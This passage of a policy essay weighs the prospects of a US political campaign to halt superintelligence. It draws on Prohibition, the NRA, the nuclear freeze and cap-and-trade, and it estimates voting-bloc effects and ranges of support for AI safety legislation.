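| Climate | 66% worried in 2026 | 1% call it their most important voting issue | Large environmental groups | Failed cap-and-trade bill; later laws partly reversed |

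The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, wanted to ban alcohol and worked through Protestant churches, which supplied speakers, voters and small donations. It judged politicians only by how they voted on alcohol, even if they drank. In 1905 it helped defeat Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened a bill on local bans, while most other Republicans on the ballot won. Politicians of both parties could see that the League's followers would switch parties. Its leading strategist, Wayne Wheeler, told a journalist that he worked the way political bosses did, with minorities of voters.

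Ohio's voters rejected statewide prohibition three times between 1914 and 1917 before approving it in 1918. By then Congress had sent a constitutional amendment to the states, which ratified it in January 1919. The new federal income tax helped the League by making the government less dependent on taxing alcohol, and the war with Germany helped by turning people against German-American brewers. Still, a movement that couldn't reliably win a majority in its home state got a national ban by using a minority's votes to swing elections.

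Prohibition lasted less than 14 years because too many people disliked living with it. A ban on superintelligence would face less resistance of this kind, since nobody would have to give up anything they already used. But if people came to believe that superintelligence could cure cancer, keeping the ban would become much harder.

Gun-rights groups also rely on a committed minority. The NRA has claimed about 5 million members, roughly 2 percent of adults. In *Firepower* (2021), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues that the NRA spent decades turning gun ownership into a shared identity, partly through its magazines, and that this made owners more willing to act when it called on them. Gun shops, clubs and shooting ranges also bring owners together regularly, even when Congress isn't considering a bill, while people who worry about superintelligence mostly meet on an internet forum.

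Gun-rights groups have an easier task, though, because they usually want to stop a bill. They can stop it in the House, in the Senate or with the president, while its supporters have to win all three. AI safety groups had the same advantage in 2025, when the moratorium on state AI laws failed, but they won't have it when they want Congress to pass a bill.

### What the nuclear freeze achieved

The nuclear freeze movement is the closest parallel to a campaign for a halt on superintelligence, since both ask rival powers to stop building something that could destroy them. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that peace groups drop their demand for America alone to stop building nuclear weapons. She told them that the great majority of Americans would support asking both superpowers to stop. In April 1980 the groups published her appeal for the United States and the Soviet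 Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how fast support for a nuclear freeze spread. In November 1980, the freeze won in 59 of the 62 Massachusetts towns that voted on it. Organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis rather than on the East Coast to show that the campaign was mainstream. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, and on 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn, about a third of American voters were able to vote on the freeze, and it won in nine of the ten states and nearly all the cities and counties where it was on the ballot. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72 percent supported the freeze and 20 percent opposed it.

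The campaign also had the support of the institutions that AI safety groups are now trying to recruit. The Catholic Church, the AFL-CIO, 25 national unions and at least one chamber in each of 23 state legislatures endorsed it. In 1982, the Federation of American Scientists hoped it would become a kind of "nuclear right to life movement", in which legislators who opposed it would lose votes.

That didn't happen on the scale its supporters wanted. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 and voted later that month to fund tests of the new MX missile. The Republican Senate rejected the resolution. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states. Many people who liked the freeze must have voted for him because of other issues. News coverage of the freeze fell sharply after 1983, and the two governments never negotiated the freeze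 Forsberg had proposed.

Wittner nonetheless considers the campaign a success. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, often met Western disarmament activists and credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and were reducing their arsenals.

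Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The Soviet economy was failing, and Gorbachev could save money by ending the arms race. Reagan had proposed scrapping all medium-range missiles in November 1981, before the New York rally. The campaign seems to have made arms control more attractive to Reagan, but he still needed a Soviet leader willing to agree to it. Advocates of an AI treaty would likewise need China's leaders to agree.

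### Why climate support didn't pass cap-and-trade

The climate movement shows that an issue can still carry little weight at elections after decades of campaigning. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026), a Yale and George Mason survey, found in April 2026 that 66 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, including 29 percent who were very worried.

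The same researchers divide the public into "Six Americas": Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. In *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal put 26 percent in the Alarmed group, up from 15 percent in 2014. Another 28 percent were Concerned and 18 percent Cautious, and the other three groups made up the remaining 28 percent.

Agreement shrinks quickly when the questions become more demanding. In November 2025, 59 percent of registered voters preferred a candidate who supported action on global warming, and 35 percent said the issue would be very important to their vote. But only 1 percent chose it as their most important issue, according to Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2025), in an earlier edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind*. Two percent said they were taking part in a campaign to influence officials,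 while another 11 percent said they would "definitely" join one. (Since so few had joined, "definitely" should be taken loosely.)

*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) explains why Congress failed to pass a climate law in 2010, when conditions looked favourable. The bill would have set a national cap on carbon emissions and let companies trade permits under it. Both presidential candidates had supported the idea in 2008, and by 2010 Democrats controlled Congress and the White House. The main group behind the bill, the US Climate Action Partnership, was a coalition of environmental organisations and large companies. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013), the companies were expected to bring in Republican votes, which the bill needed because many Democrats from coal and oil states would oppose it.

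The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted members of Congress at town hall meetings, while opponents paid for ads aimed at senators. The bill's supporters had planned for negotiations, so they had to put together a public campaign in a hurry. Republican senators who had once backed similar bills withdrew, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader gave up because no version could get 60 votes.

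Skocpol thinks the bill's opponents won through their power inside the Republican Party, not by persuading the average voter. A senator who fears a primary challenge may care little about what most voters think. Skocpol contrasts the bill with President Obama's health reform, which had a broader organised campaign and became law during the same recession. The comparison supports her case for building local networks, but it covers only one success and one failure, and health reform didn't force Democrats from coal states to choose between their party and a major local employer.

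Political consultants had advised environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health and foreign oil instead of catastrophe. AI safety groups are getting similar advice to avoid talking about extinction. Softer language alone wasn't enough for environmentalists to win, though Skocpol's account doesn't show that a blunter message would have worked.

Since then the parties have moved further apart. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans attributed global warming to human pollution. By March 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 percent, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, and the gap had grown from 20 points to 62. Only 6 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming, the lowest share on record. A Pew poll described in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026)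 found that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. Democrats' support hasn't been enough to stop Trump's second administration from quickly reversing many climate policies.

Worry about AI ending humanity may be starting to divide people politically, as climate change has. The recent 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives is close to the climate gap in 2001, though the questions and the groups compared were different. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement must avoid climate's polarisation "at all costs".

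### How a small bloc of voters changes an election

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 2 percent of them, or 6,000, choose a candidate based on AI policy. If half of those 6,000 already support the candidate with the better AI policy, only the other 3,000 switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points.

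A voting bloc worth two percentage points can decide a close general election, but not one in a district that one party usually wins by 20 points. In 2024, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican, won Iowa's 1st district by 799 votes.

The result depends heavily on how many issue voters switch. If only one in ten does, 600 people change sides and the margin moves by 0.4 points. This could easily happen if most of the bloc already votes for one party. Each voter who switches moves the margin by two votes, while someone who stays home instead of voting for their usual candidate, or a new voter who turns out because of AI, moves it by one.

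Opponents can cancel these gains. The full calculation is:

Change in margin = 2 × (switches towards the candidate − switches away)

Suppose another 3,000 voters, perhaps electricians who build data centres or people worried about China, oppose strict limits on AI. If half of them switch the other way, they cut the gain by 3,000 votes, from two points to one. If this bloc is as large as the first and as willing to switch, the gain disappears.

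Climate has opposing blocs of this kind. In April 2026, 25 percent of registered voters said they would vote only for a congressional candidate who supported using less fossil fuel, and 14 percent only for one who supported using more, according to the political half of the survey (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026). Most of the first group were probably Democrats and many of the second were conservative Republicans, so few in either group were likely to switch parties.

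A bloc can do more in a primary, where fewer people vote. If 3,000 of the 60,000 votes in a primary come from the district's issue voters and half of them switch candidates, the margin moves by five points. AI safety groups would gain from registering their supporters for primaries, especially Republican ones. Few candidates' careers have ended this way so far, but the Anti-Saloon League needed only a few defeats like Herrick's to make other politicians cautious.

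### How fast support could grow

Political movements often take longer to succeed than people worried about superintelligence think they have. The Anti-Saloon League took about 26 years to get its Prohibition amendment. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from British abolitionists, who changed public opinion quickly. But Transformer points out that they founded their committee in 1787, 20 years before the law against the slave trade. Ending slavery itself took about three more decades.

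The nuclear freeze movement grew much faster, from a published appeal to a rally of nearly a million people in 26 months, partly because Americans already knew what nuclear weapons did and peace groups had members ready to organise. By contrast, most people have never seen an AI system do anything resembling an extinction threat.

A serious accident might change that. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence article by researchers at Social Change Lab, says a movement needs shared anger, a triggering event, leaders with a clear story, money, and politicians open to change. It argues that events such as the Chernobyl disaster do more to strengthen existing movements than to create new ones. If so, a few thousand organisers recruited now could have more influence after an accident than a group that size usually would.

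In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. His reasons include job losses, government surveillance, hacking and military competition. He doesn't expect the backlash to produce a halt, and calls a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable. Even if he is right about 2028, voters newly motivated by AI might want unemployment benefits more than limits on superintelligence.

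### Realistic ranges

The ranges below are rough judgements about national support over the next few years. Agreement means support for a halt on superintelligence until it is safe. The ranges for issue voting and participation include only people whose main concern about AI is existential risk.

| Kind of support | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 30–40% of adults | 50–60% | 70–75% |
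| Vote on the issue | 0.1–0.5% of registered voters | 1–2% | 3–5% |
| Join or protest | 0.01–0.05% of adults | 0.1–0.5% | 1–2% |

The low range for agreement starts from the 30 percent who chose a halt when Quinnipiac offered milder options. The middle range includes the 58 percent who opposed building superintelligence. The high range matches the freeze's 72 percent and is close to the 69 percent in the poll published with the Pro-Human declaration. The high range assumes support would survive a well-funded opposition campaign, but the case of background checks suggests this is optimistic.

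For issue voting, the low range assumes that around one in ten of the 2 percent in *The Argument*'s poll would really change their vote. The middle range assumes that at least half would, or that the group grows. The high range would mean 5 to 8.5 million registered voters, and would probably require a frightening accident or a presidential candidate who makes extinction a major issue. In the November 2025 climate survey, 6 percent of voters called health care their most important issue. If people voted only on their top issue, nearly that many would have to name existential risk to reach the high range, though some people also switch their vote over their second or third issue.

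The low range for participation, 27,000 to 135,000 adults, is far above the turnout at AI safety protests, but it includes people who only lobby or give money. The middle range goes up to 1.35 million, which would require something like the freeze campaign. The high range is 2.7 to 5.4 million. Its upper limit is based on the NRA's claimed membership and the 2 percent of voters in climate campaigns, and both movements had decades to grow.

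A state law on audits or transparency could pass even if few people vote on the issue or take part in the movement, provided experts and a few established organisations also back the bill. New York passed the RAISE Act without a mass movement. In a state legislative race with 20,000 votes, 200 people switching sides would move the margin by two points, and a local group could find and speak to all of them. Getting the governor to sign is harder, as Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 showed. A state law halting AI development would need much more support, since companies could threaten to leave the state and Congress could preempt the law.

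Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. If Democrats gain seven seats, as projected, they will have 54 senators in January, the same number that voted for gun background checks in 2013. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would still need six Republicans. Middle-range support could persuade those Republicans to back safety tests, but only if enough of it came from Republican states. Suppose 2 million people vote in one of those states, 1 percent of them choose a candidate based on AI, and four in five of that group already vote Democratic. The Republican senator could lose at most 4,000 votes to the other side, which would move the margin by 0.4 points. A church network or a popular conservative broadcaster might worry the senator more than another national poll.

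A bill with sixty Senate votes would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In the Senate, that means 67 votes, including at least 13 Republicans, if everyone voted. Trump has preferred voluntary checks, so a strict law before 2029 would probably require either high-range support in both parties or Trump changing his mind.

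**A treaty** needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, but the votes may come easily once a president wants it. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 for the treaty scrapping medium-range nuclear missiles. Getting Reagan and Gorbachev to agree had been harder. Even high-range support in the United States couldn't make China sign, and it wouldn't create a reliable way to check China's data centres. American voters would have the most influence by electing a president who wanted to negotiate.

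A president could also make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 77 percent of registered voters supported American participation in the Paris climate agreement and 64 percent opposed Trump's decision to leave it, but he still withdrew. An AI agreement that only one party's presidents supported would last until the other party won the White House.
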